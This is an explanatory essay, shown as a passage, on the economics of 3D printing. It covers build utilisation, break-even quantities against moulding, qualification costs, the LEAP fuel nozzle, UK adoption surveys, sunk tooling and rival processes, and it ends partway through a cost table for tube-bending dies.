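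The cost of each printed blower depends on how full the printer is. A single blower printed alone would cost €448.19, more than four times the machined price. The printer has to spread and scan powder for every layer, however little it is making, so one blower takes almost nine hours while twenty take 23. A build containing only blowers needs at least ten to beat the lower machined price. With twenty, the maximum, the cost falls to €69.33 each.

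Mixed builds cost less, at €56–59 per blower, and that figure hardly changes with the number of blowers. Baumers and colleagues describe the space in a printer as fungible, meaning that a company can sell whatever one customer leaves empty to another. This is an advantage of printing over moulding, because a mould for one product cannot also make an unrelated one.

The advantage depends on other customers wanting parts in the same metal at about the same time. The model also assigns the blower a slightly low share of the cost. The blower is the tallest part in the build, so it determines the number of layers, but the model divides costs by volume and assigns most of the cost of the extra layers to the shorter parts. A printing company that charged for height as well as volume would quote more for the blower.

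Filling the printer lowers the cost per part only up to a point. When parts are stacked in layers, as they can be in nylon powder, a taller build has more chances to fail and more finished work to lose. In the nylon experiments, Baumers and colleagues found the lowest cost with the printer about three quarters full. Baumers and Holweg (2019), in *On the economics of additive manufacturing*, confirmed that the cheapest operating point was below maximum capacity. They also found that larger volumes brought no further saving once the machine was running full, although operators became more efficient with practice.

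Sæterbø and colleagues found a similar dependence on full builds in their Norwegian study. They calculated the cost of a small steel robot gripper made on a printer that cost 20 million kroner. Printed one at a time, each gripper cost about 8,205 kroner, compared with quotes of 5,624 to 7,296 kroner for machining. In a full build of 72, the cost fell to 2,725 kroner each. A build of ten achieved most of that saving, at 3,195 kroner each.

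This comparison probably overstates the case for printing. The researchers assumed that no build failed and the printer never broke down, and they warned that machining would often regain its advantage under real conditions. They had also designed the gripper for printing, which made it unusually expensive to machine.

### How far cheaper printing can lower unit cost

The blower and the gripper illustrate a general limit. If printing accounts for a share s of the unit cost, and printing becomes cheaper by a fraction d while everything else stays the same, the unit cost falls by

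s × d

If printing is 40% of a part's unit cost and becomes 75% cheaper, the unit cost falls by 30%, for example from $10 to $7. Even if printing were free, the part would still cost $6.

Each further 75% fall in the cost of printing saves less than the one before. After the first fall, printing makes up $1 of the part's $7 cost, so a second saves 75 cents, or about 11%. Almost all of the remaining cost comes from other things, and a better printer lowers it only by also reducing labour, wasted material or failures.

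For the gripper, depreciation is about 42% of the unit cost in a full build, so halving the price of the printer would save about 21%. The share is larger than for the blower partly because the gripper's printer was so expensive. For cheap printers, the share is almost zero. A $1,000 printer that lasts 5,000 hours costs 20 cents an hour. Cutting its price to $500 saves 10 cents an hour, which is less than half a minute of a technician's time costs.

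The cost of material can also cancel out a saving on the machine. At the €200 per kilogram implied by the Norwegian price, powder, including the powder in failed builds, would add about €11 to the cost of the blower, more than the €7 or so saved by halving the price of the printer.

### The break-even quantity

The alternative to printing the blower was machining it, which needs no mould. Most mass-produced plastic parts, however, are made by injection moulding. A factory pays for a mould once and then makes each copy very cheaply, usually for less than it costs to print one.

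Let F be the cost of the tooling, v the cost of each moulded part before tooling, a the cost of each printed part and Q the number of parts. Moulding costs F + vQ in total and printing costs aQ. Setting the two equal gives the break-even quantity:

Q* = F/(a − v)

Printing is cheaper than moulding until volume reaches Q*. The formula treats a as constant, which fits Baumers and Holweg's finding that extra volume does not lower the cost per part once a printer is at full capacity.

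If a mould costs $20,000, each moulded part another 50 cents and each printed part $10, printing is cheaper for runs of up to about 2,100 parts (20,000/9.50). Halving the printed cost to $5 raises this break-even quantity to about 4,400. That helps anyone who needs 3,000 parts, but a product with a run of 100,000 would still be moulded. At that quantity the mould adds only 20 cents to each part, so moulding costs 70 cents in all. The printed cost would have to fall by 93% from $10 to match it.

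Such a fall is harder to reach because cheaper printing reduces only part of the unit cost. If printing accounts for $4 of the $10 and becomes 75% cheaper, the part costs $7 and the break-even quantity rises only to about 3,100. Free printing would raise it to about 3,600. To compete for long runs, a manufacturer using 3D printing would also need much cheaper materials and far less labour per part.

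The break-even quantity rises steeply as the printed cost approaches the moulded one. It is 10,000 parts at a printed cost of $2.50 and 40,000 at $1. A process that printed plastic parts for $1 could take a good deal of work from moulders, but cheaper machines alone cannot bring the cost that low. And where a factory has already paid for its mould, F no longer affects the decision.

### Parts redesigned for printing

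Baumers and colleagues object to break-even comparisons on the grounds that design, material and process depend on one another. Printing may be a poor way to make a part designed for a mould, but it can also produce designs that are impossible to mould. Comparing the cost of making the same object both ways can therefore leave out the main reason for printing it.

The printed blower costs €34 less to make. It also has curved internal channels that guide hot air more efficiently, which reduces the power it draws from 3,000 to 2,490 watts. The researchers valued the energy saved over its life of about seven and a half years at €1,981, after discounting future savings at 2% a year.

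A benefit of this kind can enter the formula as B, the value of the better design per part:

Q* = F/(a − v − B)

If B is larger than the difference between a and v, printing is the better choice at any quantity. In the earlier example, a $10 printed part would be worth printing even in a run of a million if it saved its user at least $9.50 more than the moulded version did.

The producer may not receive that value, however. The maker of the packaging machine chose not to charge more for the improved version, so nearly all the benefit went to its customers. Redesigning and revalidating a part also costs money. Baumers and colleagues left out this expense for the blower, but said it could be significant. Like the cost of tooling, it has to be spread over the parts sold, and it comes on top of the cost of any qualification the part needs.

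The best evidence that redesign can make printing competitive beyond small batches comes from aviation. In *Metal Additive Manufacturing*, Laureijs, Bonnín Roca and colleagues (2016) compared a forged bracket for a GE aircraft engine with a printed one of equivalent performance, counting both production costs and the fuel the redesigned bracket would save over its lifetime. The printed bracket was cheaper in a wide range of scenarios, including at volumes of 2,000–12,000 a year. Because the bracket was simple and they considered their assumptions conservative, they expected other parts to benefit as well. Sequeira's thesis, which also compared printing with forging and included fuel savings, found printing competitive at low and medium volumes.

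This is a serious objection to the idea that printing can never compete beyond a few hundred parts. It applies most clearly where a lighter or better-shaped part saves money for years, as in an aircraft. A lighter storage box saves its owner almost nothing, so for such goods B is close to zero and the simple break-even formula holds. An output of 12,000 brackets a year is large for a printed metal part but small for an ordinary moulding plant. Laureijs and colleagues saw room for further savings from cheaper material, upright printing without loss of performance, and better process control that would reduce testing.

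A redesign can also reduce assembly work. GE Aerospace reports combining 855 parts of a turboprop engine into 10 printed components, which removed many machining and joining steps. A break-even calculation for any one of the original parts would not have included that saving.

3D printing has occasionally cost less than conventional production even without a redesign of the part. In 2022 MfgNewsWeb quoted GE's Eric Gatlin as saying that the company had, for the first time, replaced cast turbine parts one for one with printed versions at a lower cost. GE checked the result against quotes from four outside suppliers and identified scores of other parts it could convert. GE sells metal printers, so it has an interest in reporting such results. Turbine parts are also costly to cast and sell in far smaller numbers than household goods, so the result is better evidence about similar castings than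 about moulded plastic.

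## Materials, qualification, skills and workflow

A manufacturer that can print a part cheaply may still be unable to use or sell it. It also needs suitable powder or plastic, a designer who knows what the machine can do, equipment for finishing and inspecting parts and, for some products, a regulator's approval.

Some complementary inputs only add to the cost of a part. A firm can hire someone to smooth rough surfaces, for example, and the wages become part of the unit cost. Other inputs determine whether anyone may use the part. An airline can't fit a bracket that no regulator has accepted, even if the bracket is free. The main input of this kind is qualification, the testing and documentation that show that a material, machine and process reliably make parts fit for their use.

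A cheaper printer does nothing to get a part approved. Suppose a firm spends G on redesigning and testing a part, which has a chance h of passing. If it passes, the firm expects to make Q of them and to gain D on each compared with the existing part. Its expected gain is

hDQ − G

which is positive only if Q is greater than G/(hD). With a testing bill of $500,000, an even chance of passing and a gain of $200 per part, the firm needs to make more than 5,000 parts. A cheaper printer that raised the gain to $210 would lower that number only to about 4,760. Raising the chance of passing to 80% would lower it to 3,125. Printing avoids the cost of a mould, but qualification brings back a large one-off cost.

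Qualification matters most for aircraft, medical implants and other products whose failure could kill someone. A prototype or a desk ornament needs no regulator's approval, so qualification cannot explain why households print so few of their own goods.

### From a design to an approved part

Suppose a factory machines a titanium aircraft bracket from a solid block and now wants to print it by melting powder with a laser. The designer first removes metal from places that carry little load. The lighter shape may have hollows that trap loose powder, or need supports where no tool can reach to remove them. The designer also must choose which way up to print it. *Why is 3D Printing Developing at a Snail’s Pace?*, an article on 3DPrint.com, explains that a part's properties can vary with its orientation, its position on the build platform and the path the machine follows.

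The firm then has to control the quality of its powder. Grains of the wrong size spread unevenly and leave gaps. Titanium powder picks up oxygen with repeated use, which makes the finished metal more brittle, and traces of another alloy can contaminate a batch. Reuse is hard to avoid because most of the powder is left over after a build. In nylon printing, Baumers and Holweg put the share of powder that ends up in parts at about 10%, even in a well-packed build. Operators mix fresh powder into the old to prevent defects, and they choose the proportion partly by judgement. For an aircraft part, the firm would have to replace that judgement with a written rule.

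Engineers also have to choose the laser's power and speed, the distance between its passes and the thickness of each layer. Too little energy leaves unmelted grains between layers, while too much boils the metal and traps bubbles of gas. Either flaw can start a crack after years of vibration. Settings that suit a thick section may overheat a thin wall, so engineers print and break many samples before settling on which to use.

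Even with a good recipe, a build can go wrong. The metal cools unevenly, and the resulting stress can bend or crack the bracket. An edge that curls upwards may catch the blade that spreads the powder. A dirty lens can weaken the parts in one corner of the platform while the rest come out well.

After printing, the bracket goes into a furnace to relieve the stress. Many firms then squeeze such parts in hot, high-pressure gas to close internal voids, though this doesn't close voids that open onto the surface. The wrong temperature can also weaken the metal. Printed parts need long, expensive heat treatments to resist fatigue, according to ESRFnews (2021), the magazine of a European X-ray research centre. It says this is partly because manufacturers usually print with the same alloys they use for casting or forging, which don't necessarily suit a laser.

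A machinist removes the printed bracket's supports and cuts the holes and flat faces that have to fit other parts. The bracket's weight-saving curves make it awkward to clamp, and the cutter can expose a pore that was harmless below the surface. The MIT research brief *Additive Manufacturing* (Quinlan and Hart, 2020) suggests calling the machine a "3D printer" and the whole process "additive manufacturing", because finishing a part often takes many steps after printing.

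Inspectors measure the bracket and X-ray it for internal flaws. X-rays can miss small flaws in thick metal, and a rough surface can hide a crack. The firm also prints test bars beside the brackets and pulls the bars until they break. A strong bar is good evidence about the brackets but doesn't prove that they are equally strong, because each part cools differently.

A machined bracket is cut from a block of metal that the supplier has already made and tested, and cutting changes the metal's strength very little. A printer makes the metal and the shape at the same time, so the strength of a printed bracket depends on the powder, the machine and the settings. Approval therefore covers that particular combination. A firm that changes its powder supplier or printer model may have to repeat much of the testing, so it cannot simply move production of an approved part to a cheaper printer when one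 comes on the market.

A manufacturer can avoid some of this work by buying from a company that has already done it, but few such companies exist. *Additive manufacturing for aerospace*, also on 3DPrint.com, counted fewer than 30 US service companies that print metal from powder for aerospace. Only about a dozen were sufficiently qualified to make parts in series.

Running the printer may be the easiest skill to learn. Baumers and Holweg gave the same sequence of 14 nylon builds to an operator with three years' experience and a novice who had seen three demonstrations and done one practice build. Each had two builds fail outright. But both used the factory settings, so the experiment didn't test the harder work of designing a part or developing a recipe for a new metal.

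### The LEAP fuel nozzle

The best-known printed part to win approval is a fuel nozzle for the LEAP, a jet engine for single-aisle airliners. CFM International, a joint venture between GE and the French company Safran, makes the engine. Nusca and Zaleski (2015), in *GE’s bestselling jet engine makes 3-D printing a core component*, described the LEAP as probably the first passenger jet engine with printed fuel nozzles.

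Printing combined 18 components of CFM's fuel nozzle into one, according to Baumers and Holweg. GE Aerospace's *Manufacturing milestone* says there were about 20 components before and reports that the nozzle's tip became about 25% lighter. The printed version also has internal cooling channels, which reduce coking, the build-up of burnt fuel inside a hot nozzle. CFM chose printing for these reasons and, as Baumers and Holweg point out, did not justify the choice by a lower manufacturing cost.

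According to 3D Printing Industry's *GE Aviation celebrates 30,000th 3D printed fuel nozzle*, Morris Technologies first printed the nozzle for GE, which then bought the company in 2012. GE's factory in Auburn, Alabama, began production in 2015. The nozzle was certified in 2016, and the engine entered service that year. Getting from the first printed nozzles to airline service therefore took at least four years, not counting the earlier design work.

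GE Aerospace's *3 keys to meeting record engine demand* reports that the Auburn factory expected to make about 25,000 nozzles in 2018 with more than 40 printers, or roughly 600 per printer. CFM built 1,118 engines that year with 19 nozzles each, so it needed about 21,000 nozzles, which is consistent with the factory's expected output. Made in Alabama's *GE Aviation’s Auburn plant ships 100,000th 3-D printed fuel nozzle* reports that shipments reached 100,000 in summer 2021.

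The nozzle shows that printing can make tens of thousands of identical, safety-critical parts a year, but also how favourable the conditions had to be. In March 2015, before production began, GE had close to 8,000 engine orders, which meant about 152,000 nozzles. If qualification had cost $10 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have added about $66 to the cost of each nozzle, compared with $2,000 per part over a run of 5,000. GE could also buy the company that knew how to print the nozzle and build a factory to make it.

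Approval also tied the nozzle to a particular printer model. By 2018 GE had bought two makers of metal printers, Concept Laser and Arcam, but 3D Printing Industry reported that the nozzle was still qualified on a model from another company, EOS. Production improved after approval. GE said printing had shortened the manufacturing cycle by 40% and significantly raised the share of good parts. GE also kept a digital record of each nozzle for later inspections.

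### The slow history of new materials

In 2017, Jaime Bonnín Roca and colleagues argued that the obstacles would take decades to overcome. Their MIT Sloan Management Review article, *Getting Past the Hype About 3-D Printing*, draws on 80 interviews, factory visits, industry meetings and the history of earlier materials and manufacturing processes. They accepted that printing would make it easier to design light parts with complex internal shapes but considered near-term expectations overblown.

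According to an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, three popular predictions were unlikely to come true "in the next few decades": that printing would make complex parts as cheap and easy to produce as ordinary ones, that it would make manufacturing local, and that customised goods would replace mass-produced ones. Designers who knew what a printer could make were scarce, and large factories would keep their economies of scale. A printer can in theory switch freely from one design to another, but the article warned that safety rules might restrict how a firm could configure it.

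Carbon-fibre composites show how slowly a lighter and stronger material can spread when failure is dangerous. Researchers developed strong carbon fibres in the 1960s, and aircraft makers first used them in smaller parts. The Boeing 787, the first large airliner with a mostly composite structure, entered service in 2011. Other materials may not take half a century.

The argument is more persuasive because some of the same researchers had found that printing could compete on cost. Bonnín Roca co-wrote the 2016 study which found that a printed engine bracket was often cheaper than a forged one once fuel savings were included. He and his colleagues still expected adoption to be slow, even for parts where printing made financial sense.

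Their predictions cover several decades, so the years since 2017 are too few to show whether they were right. Gartner also expected a long wait. Aviation Week's *What Happened With 3D Printing In Aerospace?* reports that in 2019 Gartner, whose earlier shipment forecasts had been far too high, placed aerospace printing near its "trough of disillusionment" and expected it to reach productive use in another five to ten years, between 2024 and 2029.

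### How many firms use 3D printing

Most firms don't make aircraft parts, and their reasons for not printing are different. The most detailed recent evidence comes from the UK government's *Factors affecting adoption of 3D Printing by SMEs* (2025), which combines a 2024 national survey with interviews at five companies. SMEs are small and medium-sized enterprises, defined here as those with fewer than 250 employees. *Adoption of Advanced Digital Technologies and Platforms* (Massini, Sanchez-Barrioluengo and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey in full. Of the 3,175 UK firms surveyed, 17% used 3D printing.

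That figure probably overstates how common printing is. Large firms made up 49% of the sample, although they are well under 1% of British businesses. The researchers weighted the answers by region, sector and size, but large firms still seem to count heavily in the total. Outside the North-West of England, 15.8% of all firms used printing, compared with 10.9% of SMEs. If SMEs had counted in proportion to their numbers, the two figures would be almost the same. The respondents had also volunteered for an online panel, so they may be more interested in technology than most managers.

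| Firms surveyed | Share using 3D printing |
|---|---|
| UK, all sizes, 2024 | 17% |
| UK SMEs outside the North-West, 2024 | 10.9% |
| North-West SMEs, 2024 | 17.1% |
| Greater Manchester SMEs, 2022 | about 9% |
| EU, excluding services, 2024 | 24% |
| US, excluding services, 2024 | 20% |

The North-West figure comes from only 160 SMEs, of which 129 were in services and 13 in manufacturing. A sample that size could be off by about six percentage points in either direction by chance alone. An earlier survey, emailed to randomly chosen Greater Manchester firms, found eight users among 92 SMEs.

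Most of the North-West users reported only low or moderate use. Of all the SMEs in that sample, 3.8% reported low use, 7.6% moderate use and 5.7% high use. Low and moderate users were therefore about two thirds of all users, although the study's text gives 77.7%. The firms rated their own use, and "high use" could mean very different quantities at a design studio and a factory.

The study attributes the region's relatively high rate to its manufacturing tradition and its support for 3D printing, but this doesn't fit the other regions well. London, which has little manufacturing, had the highest rate at 30.5%, while the more industrial North East had 7%. Models and prototypes for service firms may account for some of London's use, or the panel may have attracted unusually keen respondents there.

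The EU and US figures do not show that Britain lags behind. They come from the European Investment Bank (2024), which asked only manufacturing, construction and infrastructure firms about 3D printing. The British figure includes services, where fewer firms make physical objects. The bank's survey also excludes finance and firms with fewer than five employees (Ipsos, *EIB Investment Survey 2025*).

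### Why the other firms don't print

The British researchers asked firms that did not use 3D printing for their reasons. A firm could choose more than one.

| Reason given by SMEs that don't print | North-West | Rest of the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 54.9% | 54.4% |
| No barriers | 22.1% | 26.6% |
| Cost | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| Lack of skills | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| Changes needed in the business | 3.9% | 2.5% |
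| Lack of capital | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Laws and regulations | 2.1% | 0.6% |

Very few firms named cost. By contrast, the *Technology Adoption Review* from DSIT, the UK's science and technology ministry, cites a survey in which more than half of firms named financial constraints as a barrier to digital adoption. It also reports that cost was the second most common barrier to using AI. Cost may still matter more to 3D printing than the answers suggest, because a manager who thinks printing is irrelevant has no reason to find out its price, and one who thinks it is far too expensive might also tick "not applicable".

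The UK government study interprets the answers mainly as a sign that many firms would benefit from printing but do not know what it can do. Its recruitment of firms for interviews gives this view some support. Researchers offered firms a free four-week loan of an £800 printer, with an engineer on site for the first two weeks. They advertised through the local Chamber of Commerce and university networks and attended a business breakfast, but recruited no companies this way. The five companies that took part already had links with research centres at the University of Manchester.

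Some of the five firms made good use of the help. A furniture maker bought a second printer, and its managers set aside money for other printing technologies. A start-up making ceramic tiles said it would probably still be using a hobby machine without the trial, because it could not have justified a better one before trying it. Another company already owned a printer but had nobody with the skills to run it well. For these firms, a lack of knowledge and skilled staff was an obstacle even though an £800 printer was affordable.

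But the poor response to the free offer may also mean that most firms had nothing they wanted to print. A construction company that took part had still not adopted printing eight months later. It had thought of printing models to show customers, but it was growing fast and had more urgent work. The trial also can't show what an average firm would do, because it included only five companies, all of which were already interested and had a manager who supported the project.

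For service firms, "not applicable" is usually a believable answer. An accountancy practice has few parts to make, however well its partners understand 3D printing. In the North-West, 57.1% of service SMEs gave this reason, compared with 39.6% of manufacturers. The manufacturing figure is inconclusive because it covers at most 13 firms, so about five answers could produce it.

The firms that saw "no barriers" are also more likely to lack a need than to lack information. Most offices could buy a lathe, but few have any use for one. The questionnaire did not include "we don't know enough about it" as a reason, so its results can't directly separate the two explanations. A better test would send engineers to a random sample of manufacturers to look for parts that would be cheaper or better if printed. Until someone does that, the most reasonable reading is that most non-users are right about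 their own business and that ignorance matters mainly among manufacturers.

### Standards, shared data and monitoring

The obstacles to getting parts approved could be reduced. Bonnin Roca, Vaishnav and colleagues expected slow adoption, but their paper *When risks cannot be seen* (2017) also proposed a way to speed it up safely. Regulators would revise their standards periodically as knowledge improved and set different requirements for companies with different technical abilities. Experienced manufacturers would then not have to wait until every newcomer could meet the same rules.

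Some recent developments support a more hopeful view. Materialise, a Belgian printing company, argued in 2025 that standards and shared material data were earning the aerospace industry's trust. That data includes "allowables", strength values that designers may rely on because laboratories have tested enough samples. Firms that share these values each have less to test. In May 2026, 3DPrint.com reported that America Makes, a US partnership between government and industry, had chosen the winners of a call for projects on qualification. The need for such a call also suggests that qualification remains difficult.

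Printers are getting better at detecting their own faults. The UK government study describes cameras that use AI to watch a plastic print and pause it if the filament tangles or stops flowing properly. This saves material and staff time, but proving that a metal bracket is strong enough to fly requires evidence about flaws that a camera cannot see.

Approved parts are also reaching aircraft in larger numbers. In December 2025 AM Chronicle, a trade publication, reported that Airbus was printing more than 25,000 flight-ready plastic parts a year. Airbus delivers nearly 800 airliners a year, so this is about 30 parts for each new aircraft, if none are spares. This is good evidence that manufacturers can repeatedly qualify printed parts, but 30 is a tiny share of the hundreds of thousands of parts in an airliner, and plastic parts generally face easier requirements than metal parts in an engine.

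Printer makers have started to sell more of the process as a package. In *The AM Adoption Problem No One Models* (2026), Rajeev Kulkarni, Axtra3D's chief strategy officer, describes a company system that connects printing, finishing, inspection and record-keeping. He argues that moving to printed production is a "system change", in which customers typically go through experiments, prototypes and pilot projects before buying production machines. Kulkarni has an interest in selling the solution, but his account of the delay is notable because a printer maker would normally prefer to promise quick sales.

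In the earlier example, a firm with a $500,000 testing bill and an even chance of approval needed to make more than 5,000 parts. If shared data cut the bill to $200,000 and better monitoring raised the chance of approval to 80%, it would need only 1,250. A cheaper printer would help much less, but this improvement depends on companies publishing test results that they paid for and that their competitors could use.

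## Established processes and the market they leave to printing

Most parts that a printer could make already come from a moulding plant, a foundry or a machine shop. The owners of those factories have paid for their tools and trained their staff, and they keep improving their methods while printing gets cheaper. In *The AM Adoption Problem No One Models*, Rajeev Kulkarni of the printer maker Axtra3D argues that his industry's largest competitor is usually the existing process rather than another printer. He calls that process "amortized, certified, staffed, documented, and trusted".

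### Tools that are already paid for

In the earlier example, a mould cost $20,000, each moulded part another 50 cents and each printed part $10, so printing was cheaper for runs of up to about 2,100 parts. That calculation applies to a firm that has not yet bought the mould. Once it has, it cannot recover the $20,000 by switching to printing. Printing is then cheaper only if each printed part costs less than 50 cents, even if the firm needs only a few hundred more.

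Suppose the cost of printing falls to $4 a part, and two manufacturers each need 4,000 parts. The first has no mould, and buying one would add $5 to each part and bring the cost of moulding to $5.50, so it prints. The second already owns a mould, so it keeps moulding at 50 cents a part.

The economist W. E. G. Salter described the same pattern in 1960, when he studied why ironmakers were slow to adopt better blast furnaces. Bessen and Nuvolari give a simple version of the argument in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*. Let c₀ be the running cost per unit of the old process, c₁ that of the new one, and r the cost of the capital needed to make one unit. A firm that builds a new plant needs a price of at least c₁ + r. The owner of an old plant has already paid for it, and so keeps producing as long as the price covers c₀. Both processes therefore stay in use until the new plants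 make enough to push the price below c₀. In the three nineteenth-century cases that Bessen and Nuvolari studied, this took a decade or more, and a shortage of people who could build and run the new equipment often prolonged it.

Firms reconsider printing when a mould wears out or a product changes. If they replace their moulds every ten years on average, and the moulds are of evenly mixed ages, they make this decision for about a tenth of their products each year. Five years after printing became cheaper for new products, half the existing products would still be moulded. Moulds may take much longer than ten years to wear out, because a hardened steel mould can make hundreds of thousands of parts. For products with short runs, firms are more likely to reconsider printing during a redesign, when they have to pay for new tooling and tests anyway.

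A mould that is already paid for gives moulding less of an advantage over printing when orders are very small. Someone has to take the mould out of storage, mount it in a machine and make trial parts. If that costs $400 and the customer wants 20 parts, each moulded part costs $20.50, made up of $20 for setup and $0.50 for moulding, so a $10 printed part is cheaper. This is one reason why spare parts suit printing better when a product is old than when it was new.

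Money already spent can also favour printing. A firm with an idle printer pays only for powder, gas, electricity and labour to run another job. Hall (2004) observes in *Innovation and Diffusion* that firms rarely abandon a new technology for an old one, because they cannot recover the cost of adopting it.

### GE's four turbine parts

GE switched four turbine parts from casting to printing after it had already paid for the casting moulds. The parts were caps for the air system of the LM9000, a gas turbine for use on land and at sea, according to GE Aviation's *Game Changer* (2021). GE expected printing to cut their cost by up to 35%. The project took ten months from choosing the parts to printing the final prototypes, while GE said casting usually takes 12 to 18 months or more.

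The moulds offered little protection because, in investment casting, the permanent mould shapes only a wax copy of the part. The foundry coats the wax in ceramic, melts it out, pours in the metal and breaks the shell, so every part needs a new wax copy and a new shell. Even with the full 35% saving, a cast cap cost about one and a half times as much as a printed one. In the plastic example, by contrast, a moulded part costs a twentieth as much as a printed one once the firm owns the mould.

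GE also chose its parts carefully. It used a cobalt-chrome alloy it had already qualified, on a printer its engineers knew well. The four caps shared a basic shape, and the team rearranged the build to fit four at a time instead of three, with about the same print time. The project came about because the pandemic had left printers idle at the Auburn factory. A firm that had to buy a printer for the same job might have saved less.

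GE made the printer itself, and staff from the division that sold it helped to calculate the return on each part. Its engineers also wanted an alternative to casting because only a few suppliers make investment castings for aviation, and one could raise its prices or stop making a part. The case is still good evidence that printing can displace an established process on cost, although GE expected to save at most 35%.

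### Rival processes also improve

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that forecasters underestimate old technologies. *Factors affecting the diffusion of technology* (Rosenberg, 1972) is usually cited for the idea that an established technology improves when a new one competes with it, which slows the spread of the new one. Hall calls this "last gasp" improvement. The standard example is the sailing ship, which became much more productive during the nineteenth century as steamships appeared.

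Filatrella and De Liso (2019), in *Predicting one type of technological motion*, turn the idea into a model of two firms, one with an old technology and one with a new. Each firm's share of the market depends on how well its technology performs compared with its rival's. Each spends money on research, and its performance P changes from one period to the next as follows:

P(t + 1) = P(t) + γR(t) exp(−P_M / (P_M − P(t)))

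R is research spending, γ measures how well that spending turns into better performance, and P_M is the physical limit of the technology. Progress slows as performance nears the limit. At half the limit, a dollar of research yields about 37% of the improvement it yielded at the start, and at nine tenths it yields almost none. The new technology has the higher limit and eventually overtakes the old one, but it does so later, and at a higher level of performance, than if the old technology had not improved.

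Historians dispute whether the threat from a new technology causes old technologies to improve. In *The response of old technology incumbents to technological competition*, Howells (2000) re-examined two supposedly classic cases, found the effect in neither and concluded that it was probably rare. In *The “sailing ship effect”*, Mendonça (2013) found that shipbuilders had modernised sailing ships before steam became an effective competitor. These findings weaken Rosenberg's account of why old technologies improve, but to forecast printing's spread, we need to know only whether they improve.

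Even slow improvement in a rival process can greatly delay the point at which printing catches up. In the earlier example of a 100,000-part run, each part costs 70 cents to mould and $10 to print. If the printed cost fell by 10% a year and the moulded cost stayed the same, printing would catch up in about 25 years. If the moulded cost also fell, by 3% a year, it would take about 35.

Cheaper tooling matters most for short runs, where printing has its main advantage. Halving the price of the mould halves the break-even quantity, from about 2,100 parts to 1,050. To win back orders between those two sizes, the cost of printing would have to fall from $10 a part to $5.25.

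Moulding and machining companies have moved towards fast work and small orders, which were once among 3D printing's main selling points. Online manufacturers such as Protolabs and Xometry take a customer's digital design, quote a price automatically and can often deliver machined parts within days. Protolabs also cuts moulds in aluminium, which is quicker to machine than hardened steel. Both companies offer 3D printing as well, so a customer can compare prices before ordering.

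Casting has improved for large runs too. From 2020, Tesla replaced about 70 parts in the rear underbody of its Model Y with one or two large aluminium castings. Printing can also combine many engine parts into one, but a car factory needs hundreds of thousands of copies a year, far more than metal printers could make at a competitive cost. These examples show that competing processes kept improving after 2010, but not how fast the average cost of moulding, casting or machining fell.

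Printing has contributed to some of the improvement. Printed metal moulds shorten each moulding cycle, which lowers the cost that a printed part has to beat. Mould makers can also print moulds in resin. If such a mould cost $1,000 and moulded parts still cost 50 cents each, the break-even quantity would fall to about 105 parts. Resin moulds wear out quickly, so they suit only small batches, but those are the batches that printing would otherwise win. Foundries print wax patterns and sand moulds, which let them cast a few parts without buying permanent tooling. In each case the printing industry gains a sale, but the finished part is still made by the older process.

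### Waiting for a better printer

Rosenberg also argued that fast progress in a new technology can itself delay adoption. In *On technological expectations* (1983, first published in 1976), he says that firms base their decisions partly on what they expect from future technology. Turning down a profitable machine makes sense if a firm expects a much better one soon, though it may look irrational to someone who assumes that machines will stay the same.

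The reason to wait can be strong. Suppose a $400,000 printer would save a firm $100,000 a year for eight years. Ignoring interest, the firm would gain $400,000 by buying it now. But next year's model will cost the same and work twice as fast, and the firm has enough work to save $200,000 a year with it. If the firm waited a year and then used the new printer for seven years, it would gain $1 million. If it bought both, it would gain $700,000 plus the resale price of the old printer, which would be low because the printer had just become outdated.

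More generally, let s be the yearly saving from today's printer, T the number of years the firm plans for, Δ the extra yearly saving from next year's model and D the fall in its price. Waiting a year is better if

(T − 1)Δ + D > s

With these figures, the delay is worthwhile if the yearly saving improves by about 14% or the price falls by more than $100,000. A one-in-seven chance of the faster model is also enough to justify waiting, provided the firm buys today's printer a year late if that model doesn't appear.

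The formula also shows why buyers of cheap printers have less reason to wait. If a $1,000 printer saves its user $1,000 a year, waiting a year for a $500 price cut means giving up $1,000 to save $500. Expensive industrial printers pay for themselves more slowly, so an expected improvement gives their buyers more reason to wait.

In *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, Weiss (1994) tested Rosenberg's argument on firms that expected their current technology to improve and found support for it. The best year to look for such an effect in 3D printing is 2015, when sales by the two leading printer makers weakened. Stratasys (2016) reported revenue of $696.0 million for that year, down 7% from $750.1 million in 2014.

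Several new printers were on the way at the time. HP claimed that the one it was preparing would be ten times faster than popular competing technologies and twice as cost-efficient, according to Fox Business' *Is Competition Hurting 3D Systems and Stratasys?*. The article adds that managers who spend more than $1 million on equipment need to be sure it won't soon become obsolete. In 3DPrint.com's *Fear of Rapid Innovation*, Brian Drab, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, asked "Why not wait?" and said that companies would look silly if they bought a printer with 5% of the speed of the next one.

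Other analysts blamed the printers and the earlier boom. *Once Booming, 3D Printing Companies are Now Contemplating Layoffs* (Zaleski, 2015) quotes Holden Lewis of the investment bank Oppenheimer, who said customers were finding the machines "somewhat difficult to use". Lewis also thought the two leading makers had invested too heavily because they expected growth to continue. According to *3D Systems Corporation's Most Disappointing Segment in 2016 So Far* (Fox Business, 2016), the prevailing theory was that customers already had more printers than they needed and were using those more intensively.

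Sales of printing materials give some support to that theory. At 3D Systems, they rose 7.5% in the first half of 2016, to $79.1 million, while demand for its printers stayed weak, so customers were evidently still printing. But materials sales would also have risen if customers were making do with old machines until HP's arrived, so these figures fit both explanations. Competitors may also have taken some sales, since the industry as a whole grew in 2015.

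Some buyers probably did wait for HP's printers, but the evidence comes from analysts' comments, not a survey of buyers. Waiting can explain a lull of a year or two. It is a poor explanation for printing's small share of manufacturing a decade later, because the printers went on sale in 2016 and anyone still waiting could then buy one.

### How much of manufacturing suits printing

Printing a part can cost more than machining it even at low volume, the usual sign that a part might suit printing. *Comparative Costs of Additive Manufacturing vs. Machining*, by Previtali, Demir and colleagues, examines dies for machines that bend metal tubes. In 2015 the manufacturer, BLM Group, made 360 of these dies in 287 versions, so most versions were made only once that year. Printing the whole year's output would have cost 60% more than milling it from solid metal.

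A very short run gives printing an advantage over moulding or casting, but not necessarily over milling, which needs no mould and can also switch between designs. Because the tooling cost in the break-even formula is zero for milling, the break-even quantity is also zero whenever a printed part costs more to make than a milled one. Milling is then cheaper for a run of any length.

The dies were too much work for one printer but not enough to keep two busy, so the researchers assumed two printers that ran only 48% of the time. Their cost breakdown can be used to estimate the effect of better conditions.

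| Conditions | Cost of printing (milling = 100) |
|---|---|
| As studied | 160 |
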